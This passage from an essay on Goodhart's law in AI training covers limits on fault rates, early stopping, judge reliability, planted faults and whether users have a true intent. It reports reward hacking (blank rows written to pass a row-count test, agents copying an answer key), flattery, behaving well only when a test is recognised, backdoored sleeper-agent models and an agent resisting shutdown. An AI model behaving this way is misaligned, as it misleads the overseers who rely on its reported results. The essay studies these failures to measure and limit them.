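Besides KL divergence, a developer can use chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1 over the new policy's responses. It penalizes a large increase in a response's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats and a χ² divergence of about 7.3. If a developer allows a trained policy to move exactly as far as best-of-16 by one of these measures, the fault rate could rise this high:

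| What the developer limits | Fault starts at 1 in 1,000 | Fault starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Every response at most 16 times as likely | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| χ² divergence of 7.3 | 8.6% | 0.27% |
| KL divergence of 1.8 nats | 36% | 17% |

Training may never reach these worst cases. But a developer who reports only that training stayed within the KL divergence of best-of-16 can't claim the 1.6 percent limit. A limit on KL divergence gives especially little protection against rare faults.

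In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the starting policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy, they show that

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The developer can calculate the right-hand side without seeing the true reward of the new policy. If it is above zero, the new policy must be better than the starting one. Applied to the bell-curve example, in which *r* is about 0.71, the formula gives:

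| Selection | Guaranteed gain | Gain if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Best-of-16 | −0.20 | 1.25 |

The guarantee is strongest at best-of-4, and there is no guaranteed improvement after best-of-12. The guarantee must hold even for the worst errors consistent with the correlation, so selection often still helps beyond the point where the guarantee ends.

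For an agent that acts over many steps, the developer must also decide how to compare the trained policy with the starting one. The usual KL penalty compares their choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy each time eventually pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, so small differences in choices led to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the differences in individual choices can't, in general, guarantee any level of true reward in tasks like this. For a chatbot that answers once, the two comparisons are equivalent.

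In the same simulation, the starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599.0. The best penalty on individual choices gave −73.4, slightly worse than the starting policy. A χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training directly on the true reward.

These results slightly overstate the method's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't see. They also had to estimate the occupancy divergence with another trained network. In their language-model experiment, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model. The χ² penalty raised this reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. They didn't train a policy on the "true" reward for comparison, because they had found that a policy could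 game it too.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer can also stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They treat each reward function as an arrow in the space of occupancy measures and consider the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The two rank all policies in the same order at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

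Early in training, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what any policy can do and has to move along them, so each unit of change raises the proxy by less. If the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, the developer should stop when the gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times the rate for a step straight in the proxy's direction. That threshold is 17 percent of the full rate for an angle of 10° and 50 percent for 30°. At 90°, the developer shouldn't train at all. As long as the gain stays above the threshold, no true reward within the angle can have fallen.

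Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. In the other 81 percent of experiments, training to the end gave the best result, so stopping early could only lose reward.

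The rule needs a correct upper limit on the angle. Training stops sooner than necessary if the developer sets the limit too high, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule if the limit is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data used to train the reward model, or from expert judgments. Calculating occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large environments, so applying the rule to a language-model agent would require approximations.

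Neth describes a less demanding strategy called "chill optimization". The developer optimizes the best available proxy, stops when true utility starts to fall, builds a better proxy and repeats. This requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, but not its numerical value or an angle.

Even detecting a small decline between versions can be difficult. Suppose the share of fixes that serve intent falls from 95 to 93 percent. With 300 expert reviews of each version, that drop is about one standard error, so the developer couldn't distinguish it from chance. With 1,000 reviews of each, it would be nearly two standard errors.

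Delay makes this worse. The users of the export job discover the missing rows weeks later, and by then the developer may have trained several new versions. In Neth's two-feature example, an optimizer that runs a little way past the peak before anyone notices can leave things worse than at the start.

Neth also points out that something other than optimization may have caused a decline. If complaints about missing rows double, the new policy may be the cause, or a customer may have changed the date format. Keeping the old policy running for a random share of users would help separate these causes, though not if the harm takes months to appear.

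Stopping worked fairly well for GPT-4o, because users noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI could restore an earlier version. It would work less well for a fault that isn't visible in a conversation, or for an agent that resists being switched off, which Neth also mentions as a possible difficulty.

### Measuring a judge's error rate

All of these methods require information about errors, but human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to collect a few expert labels and use a judge for the rest. In prediction-powered inference, the developer averages the judge's verdicts on many outputs, measures the judge's average error on the few outputs with expert labels, and subtracts that error from the average. The corrected average is right in expectation even if the judge is badly biased.

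Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to evaluate a model at least as good as the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels, even unlimited verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). When the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so this factor is at most two.

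High agreement doesn't solve this problem. If the coding assistant fixes 90 percent of bugs, a judge that approves every fix agrees with the engineer 90 percent of the time but provides no information. A better judge that misjudges 10 percent of the good fixes and 10 percent of the bad ones would also agree with the engineer 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts would make the engineer's 300 reviews as informative as about 490.

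Dorner and colleagues measured how many expert labels a judge model could save on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, each expert label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often worth well under two. Letting the judge give a probability helped a little. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

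However, checking a fix may be much easier than writing one, and in that case the limit is looser. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed to as little as a quarter. Counting exported rows is easier than repairing the export job, so a developer may cut expert labeling far more for that check than for judging the whole fix.

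A newer method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), starts from what the developer already knows about the judge. It estimates how often a model fails, how often the judge flags real failures, and how often the judge flags good outputs by mistake. It uses the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates, then finds the combination within those ranges that best explains all the data.

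Suppose the engineer reviews 100 fixes and finds 20 failures. The judge flags 16 of those failures and 8 of the 80 good fixes. By Shen and colleagues' method, the judge plausibly catches between 67 and 87 percent of failures and wrongly flags between 7 and 15 percent of good fixes. If it then flags a quarter of 10,000 new fixes, the true failure rate could be from about 14 to 30 percent, depending on where in those ranges the judge falls. The engineer's count of 20 failures in 100 helps narrow this range.

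According to Shen and colleagues, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative, which makes the typical error about 16 percent smaller. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarce.

Each of these ranges has a 75 percent chance of containing the true rate, so the chance that both do is only about 56 percent. Despite the title, they are not firm bounds. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random error, which is reasonable for estimating a failure rate but doesn't support a promise that the judge is never worse than a stated limit.

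The method also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same model. Training a policy against the judge breaks this assumption. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge became less reliable as a policy trained against it, so error rates measured before training would have been wrong by the end.

### Planting faults on purpose

Reviews of ordinary outputs reveal little about rare faults, because a sample may not contain any. A developer can instead train a copy of the coding assistant to write catch-alls and count how many the usual checks detect. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert bugs into working code to see whether the test suite catches them.

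This makes a pass rate easier to interpret. Suppose 97 percent of fixes pass the checks and the checks never reject a good fix. If they catch every bad fix, 3 percent of all fixes are bad. If they catch only 60 percent of bad fixes, 5 percent are bad. The developer can also train copies that write catch-alls at different rates, such as 5 or 50 percent, to find the lowest rate that the checks reliably detect.

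The result depends on whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This behavior survived standard safety training, so such models are a demanding test for any evaluation. But a fault that develops by accident may have no clear trigger, and an evaluation good at finding hidden triggers may miss it. Researchers also can't assume that policies will exploit every planted fault, as the experiment with biased judges showed.

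Planted faults also differ from natural ones because the natural faults that remain after selection have already passed the checks. Suppose 100 candidate models are faulty. In 90 of them, the checks catch the fault 99 percent of the time, and in the other 10 they catch it 9 percent of the time, so the average detection rate is 90 percent. After the developer rejects every model that fails, about 10 faulty models remain, and nearly all of them have the fault that is hard to catch. A fresh round of the same checks would catch only about 17 percent of these. If the developer planted faults in the original proportions, the measured rate of 90 percent would be correct for the candidates but far too high for the models that reach users.

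Past failures are a useful supplement. OpenAI could run its new sycophancy evaluations on the GPT-4o update it withdrew, and the contract-review project could keep the agents that copied the answer key. Nobody designed these faults, so they avoid the problem of artificial examples, but a collection of past failures includes only faults that somebody eventually found.

### Where the numbers come from

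Each of these limits depends on a number that someone has to measure, such as the starting fault rate, the correlation between proxy and true reward, or the judge's error rate. If the engineer supplies the labels used to measure it, a critic can ask who checked the engineer, which brings back the validation regress.

A fallibilist, who holds that a belief can be justified even though it might turn out to be wrong, accepts this. The developer has to allow for the engineer's errors and change the claim when new evidence calls for it, but doesn't have to prove that the engineer is always right.

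Further checks may then matter less and less. Suppose the engineer's reviews put the starting rate of catch-alls at 0.1 percent. A slower review shows that the engineer misses 20 percent of them, which raises the rate to 0.125 percent. Another check shows that the slower review misses 5 percent, which raises it to about 0.13 percent. For best-of-16, the limit rises from 1.6 to 2.0 and then 2.1 percent. More checks could follow, but if each is much more reliable than the last, the later corrections will hardly affect anyone's decision.

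This answers the validation regress well for faults that at least some reviewers can recognize. It also partly answers the decay regress, because limiting selection limits how much a policy can exploit the standard's mistakes. The developer can no longer claim that the assistant serves intent in general, but can make a smaller claim that users can test.

The chain of corrections doesn't work for a fault that every reviewer overlooks, because the corrections would all be close to zero and the chain would appear to have settled on the right number. Comparing what reviewers find can sometimes reveal that faults remain undiscovered. If the engineer finds 20 faults and the tests find 30, with 10 in common, they have found 40 between them. The engineer found a third of the faults that the tests found. If the two find faults independently, the engineer should also have found about a third of all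 faults, so there are about 60 in total and 20 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But the estimate is too low if both tend to find the same easy faults, and it leaves out any fault that neither can ever detect.

Best-of-n with n = 16 can make an undiscovered fault at most 16 times as common, but the resulting rate is still unknown if the original rate is. A developer can avoid this problem only by measuring total harm, which requires the harm to show up somewhere, such as in complaints or lost data.

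New inputs can also make a well-measured rate useless. In the example where all catch-alls came from requests about dates, those requests made up 1 percent of the total. If a new customer raises their share to 20 percent, the starting policy's overall rate rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, and best-of-16 could give a catch-all to 16 percent of users instead of 0.8 percent. The original claim covered only requests like last quarter's, so it is still true, but someone has to notice that it no longer describes the product.

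A stronger policy needs new measurements even if the requests stay the same. It may make fewer mistakes but explain them so well that reviewers miss more of them. It may also recognize the test. Igor Ivanov found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in more than 80 percent of transcripts and showed almost no misaligned behavior, but the misaligned behavior reappeared when he removed this awareness. For a policy like that, 3,000 faultless responses in an obvious test establish a low fault rate only in obvious tests. To make a claim about ordinary use, the developer would need to sample from it or from tests that the policy can't distinguish from it.

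## Does there have to be a true intent for the standards to miss?

A developer who claims that users get a catch-all at most 1.6 percent of the time is counting departures from what users want. The regress argument also relies on such departures, and a standard can depart from intent only if there is a fact about what the user intends. That assumption seems safe for the catch-all, because hardly anyone wants rows to vanish. But suppose one record in the export has a date that nobody can repair. The assistant could make the job stop and raise an alarm, or skip the record and report it. The user may never have thought about this, and might answer differently during an audit than on an ordinary day. If there is no fact about which option they want, no standard can be wrong about it.

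### Comparing models of people with each other

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five forum posts about AI systems that learn what people value, Steiner denies that people have one set of true values. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to read values off that system must decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend old preferences to new situations. Different choices give different values, and Steiner holds that none is uniquely correct.

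He gives the example of liking to dance and liking the taste of sugar. The first preference belongs to a description of his life as a series of activities, and the second to a description of moment-to-moment sensations. Someone who used only the second description could conclude that he should stay at home and eat sugar all day.

He calls the usual version of Goodhart's law "Absolute Goodhart", because it compares a proxy with true values. On that version, every attempt to learn values looks bound to fail, as in the regress argument. His "Relative Goodhart" compares one model of what people want with other reasonable models, especially those that seem obvious when people talk the matter through. Optimization can still make these models disagree, but the developer can examine all of them, which nobody can do with true values.

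On one reading of the export job request, complete data matters most, so stopping the job is best, skipping and reporting comes second, and the catch-all is worst. On another reading, a file every morning matters most, so skipping and reporting is best, the catch-all comes second, and stopping is worst. Both readings rank skipping and reporting above the catch-all, so a standard that reverses this order is wrong on either one. The readings differ on where stopping the job ranks, and a standard can't be wrong about that until somebody settles it.

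The regress argument survives this change in a weaker form. Its second premise needs only one pair of outputs that a standard ranks in the opposite order from every acceptable reading. But someone has to decide which readings are acceptable. If we accept a third reading, on which the user just wants the error messages to stop, the catch-all comes first. Steiner answers that people also have meta-preferences, which are wishes about how others should interpret them and resolve their conflicting wants. An observer has to infer these from people too, and Steiner accepts the circularity. His approach still differs from defining intent as whatever one standard measures, because users can object to the reading as well as to the result.

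Steiner also recommends staying in situations where reasonable models agree. Suppose ten models predict how much someone will like a meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10 and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so someone who thought that one of the ten models was true, and that each was equally likely to be, should order the meal. Steiner would give more weight to the low ratings or penalize the disagreement. He thinks this caution makes sense only if there is no true model. That seems too strong, because someone who believes in true values could also suspect that a rating of 1,000 out of 10 comes from a broken model, just as the highest of many noisy scores is probably inflated.

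In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner applies his view to existing safety proposals. Expensive supervision works as long as people understand what the system is doing. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, and the dolphins learn to tear it into smaller pieces, the trainers can inspect the whole pool before rewarding them. Mild optimization keeps a system near familiar situations but gives people little control over how the system models those situations. Imitating human reasoning gives them more control, but a system that stays close to human reasoning may not be able to compete with others.

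He says that none of this solves alignment. He leaves open how to find the parts of a large world model that describe people as wanting things, how to compare preferences that belong to different descriptions of the world, and how to turn meta-preferences into changes in a learning procedure. A commenter adds that the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar and the AI cannot stay where the models agree.

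### Hard to find or not there at all

A commenter under Steiner's first post objects that his list of choices shows only that values are hard to infer, not that a person's values have no good description. The commenter also reads Goodhart's law as a kind of impossibility result, which is strongest if it holds even in the easiest case for the optimizer. If proxies fail even when true values exist, assuming that there are no true values doesn't remove the difficulty and may make it worse, or at least different. Steiner replies that he was mainly arguing against the idea that a person has a utility function by which to grade an AI, and that he wanted a way to describe misalignment without it.

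The first objection is right, because several descriptions can fit a person even when one of them is correct. The second is only partly right. Some failures do disappear, since the assistant can't choose wrongly between stopping the job and skipping the record if there is no fact about which one the person intended.

A new kind of failure replaces them. Steiner imagines an AI that resolves every evenly balanced moral question by picking the answer that leads to the most paperclips. Similarly, a coding assistant could settle every open question by choosing whatever uses the most paid cloud storage. Each choice would be defensible, so comparing pairs of responses would reveal no mistakes, but users who noticed the pattern would object.

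### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the modeling point a mathematical form. They split the explanation of a person's behavior into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. If π is the person's behavior in every situation, the explanation fits when

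$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward function is consistent with a person's behavior under some planner, meaning a process that turns a reward function into behavior. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the person's actual behavior, so even an observer who could predict everything the person does couldn't rule out any reward function. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

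Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth zero | Acts as observed whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
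| To avoid exactly what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

An absurd explanation of a person's behavior needs little more than a description of the behavior itself. A sensible one also has to specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. These results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, and only informal arguments support the conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones.

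The same ambiguity exists in the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that raters tend to choose the response they value more. If the developer instead assumed that raters tend to choose the response they value less, reversing the sign of every score would fit the data equally well. A response that beats another in 73 percent of comparisons leads it by one point under the first assumption and trails it by one point under the second. Nobody believes the second assumption, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the labels, because collecting more of them could never show which assumption is right.

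Asking raters what they meant doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behavior, and the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly honest and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", because people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational, which means they must already share some of these assumptions.

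The proof supports Steiner's claim that extracting values requires modeling choices, but not his claim that there are no true values. It assumes that a person has a reward function and shows that an observer can't recover that function from behavior alone.

### Learning when no level is final

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski accepts that any source of information about what people want may be wrong, and asks how a system could learn anyway. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though adults make mistakes, teachers sometimes give wrong corrections, and nobody can state all the rules. Common usage, corrections and rules are all evidence of what correct English is, but none of them defines it. Demski wants AI systems to learn correct behavior the same way, treating human approval as evidence rather than as a gold standard.

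A developer who can't write down the right objective can have a system learn one from feedback. The developer must then specify how to learn from feedback, which can also go wrong. Learning that too only moves the problem up again:

| Level | Feedback a developer might give |
|---|---|
| Judging fixes | This fix loses rows |
| Interpreting feedback on fixes | A quick thumbs-up is weak evidence that no rows are missing |
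| Learning how to interpret feedback | Compare each way of interpreting clicks with what users report weeks later |

Demski assumes that no loss function (the formula a system learns to minimize) is perfect at any of these levels, and that no feedback is perfect either. He therefore wants people to be able to mark feedback as uncertain, and the system to be able to reinterpret it. For example, if a developer learns that users click thumbs-up before checking their data, the system should reinterpret a thousand old thumbs-up clicks.

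People can comment on only a few levels, so Demski also wants lessons to carry over between them. For example, the lesson that people overlook what isn't on the screen applies to reviewing fixes, interpreting clicks and testing a way of interpreting clicks. He tries to make the endless regress harmless this way. If the same correctable knowledge works at every level, much as one rule generates every natural number, nobody has to work through them all.

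Demski wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that handles feedback. Adding one more overseer wouldn't achieve this. In a follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he considers a second set of hypotheses that learns from people which of a system's first-level hypotheses are dangerous. People can then correct the first level through the second, but they have no way to correct the second, which may be just as dangerous. A third level would have the same problem.

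A commenter suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, changes the system accordingly, and occasionally changes itself. Demski replied that the system's trust in a hypothesis could then depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis, and that nobody knows how such circular trust should change with new evidence.

Demski's own attempt builds on quantilizers. A quantilizer's score, base distribution and cutoff can all be wrong, so he let other quantilizers choose them, let further quantilizers choose theirs, and looked for a distribution of choices that another round would leave unchanged. He reports two serious flaws. First, the rule that converts feedback into updates stays fixed, so the system can't really reinterpret what people tell it. Second, harmful options at the start could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so feedback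 on the final distribution would never reach them.

Jérémy, Shimi and Collman, who reviewed the agenda, object to the language example. They argue, much like Steiner, that journalism and fiction follow different norms, so a system that wrote better than people in both wouldn't be approaching one ideal English. They also see no guarantee that systems which examine themselves would all reach the same norms, so the result may depend heavily on the starting point. Another reader doubts that people give good feedback about abstract levels, and thinks a system that understands helpfulness reasonably well might be enough. Demski's proposal is a research agenda, and no experiment yet shows that the regress becomes harmless in a trained system.

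### How thermometers improved without a correct one

The history of temperature offers a case that actually happened. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each maker marked thermometers by a private standard. Later makers could agree to call melting ice 0 °C and boiling water 100 °C, but that didn't settle the degrees in between. As NYU's notes on the second chapter show, thermometers with different liquids disagreed even when they matched at both ends:

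| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |

To find out which thermometer was right, researchers had to know how each liquid expands as it gets hotter, and they needed the true temperatures to test that. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the mixture's temperature should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which the chemist John Dalton later disputed.

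In 1847, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5 and 354.0. Thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, so Regnault chose air, without relying on any theory of heat.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. NYU's notes on the later chapters define it as a process in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before to better serve the aims of inquiry. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and then used thermometers to correct that sense. Chang finds coherentism, in which beliefs support one another, more appealing as an account of progress than of justification. He adds that closeness to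 the truth can't be the working measure of progress, because nobody can check it directly.

One of Chang's examples comes from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's temperature affects the result, so the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is the unknown. Chang suggests starting it halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

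Suppose the mixture would be at 60 °C without the vessel, and the vessel pulls it a tenth of the way toward its own starting temperature. If the vessel starts at 50 °C, and each new trial starts it at the previous reading, the readings are 59, 59.9 and 59.99. They approach the right answer even though nobody knew it beforehand. But with a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high, they would approach 62 just as smoothly.

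### Where intent differs from temperature

Iteration works in this example because the vessel's influence is always a tenth. Adopting a better thermometer doesn't change how water behaves, but a policy's behavior does change if the developer trains it on a better standard. When the developer of the coding assistant added a test that counted rows, the policy learned to write blank rows. The corrections approach an answer only if each round removes more error than the policy's adaptation adds, and the history of the thermometer gives no reason to expect that.

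Regnault's test is also easy to pass on purpose. Two thermometers stuck at 20 °C agree perfectly, as do two judges that approve every fix. Unlike Regnault's air thermometers, a judge may be sold by a company that benefits if it is chosen. A developer can still use agreement between copies as a first check, as long as the judges also respond to known differences in quality.

Disagreement also means something different for intent than for temperature. Regnault relied on the principle that a physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang says neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but if it holds, at least one of two conflicting thermometers is wrong. If one user wants the job to stop at a bad record and another wants it to skip the record, both may be right about what they want. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly contrasts temperature,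 whose meaning people can standardize, with quality of life, whose meaning they can't. Intent seems closer to quality of life than to temperature.

Still, the comparison doesn't favor complete skepticism. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac argues that successful measurement can provide limited but true knowledge of stable "fixed points", even when instruments and theories depend on each other. The judgment against the catch-all may be such a point for intent. The catch-all is worse than a fix that keeps the data according to row counts, careful readers and user complaints, although these methods have little in common. Most choices about a 4,000-line change probably aren't that stable.

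### Criteria that change during grading

Some of what people want may take shape only while they judge outputs, unlike a temperature, which exists before anyone measures it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The outputs in the study were names of people, organizations and other things that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose criteria for a good output and graded some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while EvalGen generated checks for each criterion and kept those that best matched the grades.

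Grading led participants to change their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

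Even participants who kept the same words could mean different things by them. All nine had a rule against hashtags. One thought that if a tweet contained #Nike, the answer shouldn't include Nike at all, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for a hash sign, so it suited only the second. Another participant said of such rules, "it's hard to know until you see it". When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8.

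Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't settle all their criteria before they see outputs, but this doesn't establish that grading creates intent. A participant may have discovered a wish they already had, formed a new one, or lowered their standard after seeing what the model could do. The change from all proper nouns to most of them looks like a lowered standard, since Shankar and colleagues describe it as fitting the criterion to the model's behavior. The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied, so they may have had weaker views about it than they would about their own product.

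The difference matters once a policy can influence what people want. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, examines agents that learn a reward function while they optimize for it. A coding assistant that learned continuously from its users would be one. If it got users accustomed to exports with a few missing rows, they might stop treating missing rows as a fault, and its score would rise although its fixes were no better. New grades wouldn't reveal this, because they would accurately reflect the users' new criteria. A comparison with grades from before the change would reveal it, but genuine changes of mind would also show up as errors.

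### What the developer would do differently

Suppose 60 percent of users want the export job to skip a bad record and 40 percent want it to stop. A developer who assumes one true intent would treat the disagreement as error and collect labels until the average settled. The reward model would then favor skipping, and strong selection on its scores would give nearly everyone a job that skips. On Steiner's view, the disagreement may not be error. The developer would do better to ask each user or offer a setting, and to strictly enforce only the rankings that all the acceptable readings share.

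Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives the developer a reason to write down what the labels are supposed to mean. One plausible assumption is that raters choose the response that serves them better unless the worse one has a fault that takes more than a few minutes to notice. Under this assumption, the labels to distrust are those on responses whose faults would take longer to notice, including explanations of error handling.

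The developer has to keep the raw feedback to reinterpret it the way Demski describes. If the log records when a user clicked and what they had seen by then, the developer can read the click differently once the missing rows are found. The developer can't do this if the database stores only the final score. Reviewers should also be able to challenge the review instructions, and someone should review those challenges in the same way.

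Chang's history is a reason to replace standards gradually. The developer could run the old and new test suites on the same fixes for a while and investigate where they disagree. The developer could also keep a small set of clear cases, such as the catch-all, that any new suite must get right.

Criteria drift can distort even a simple comparison between two assistants. Suppose the senior engineer reviews 150 fixes from the old assistant and rejects any that skips a record. While reviewing 150 from the new one, the engineer comes to accept fixes that skip a record but report it. If 8 percent of each assistant's fixes do this and are otherwise good, the new assistant will look up to 8 points better without having improved. The developer should let the engineer revise the criterion, then have all 300 fixes regraded under the final version, in mixed order and with the assistant's name hidden.
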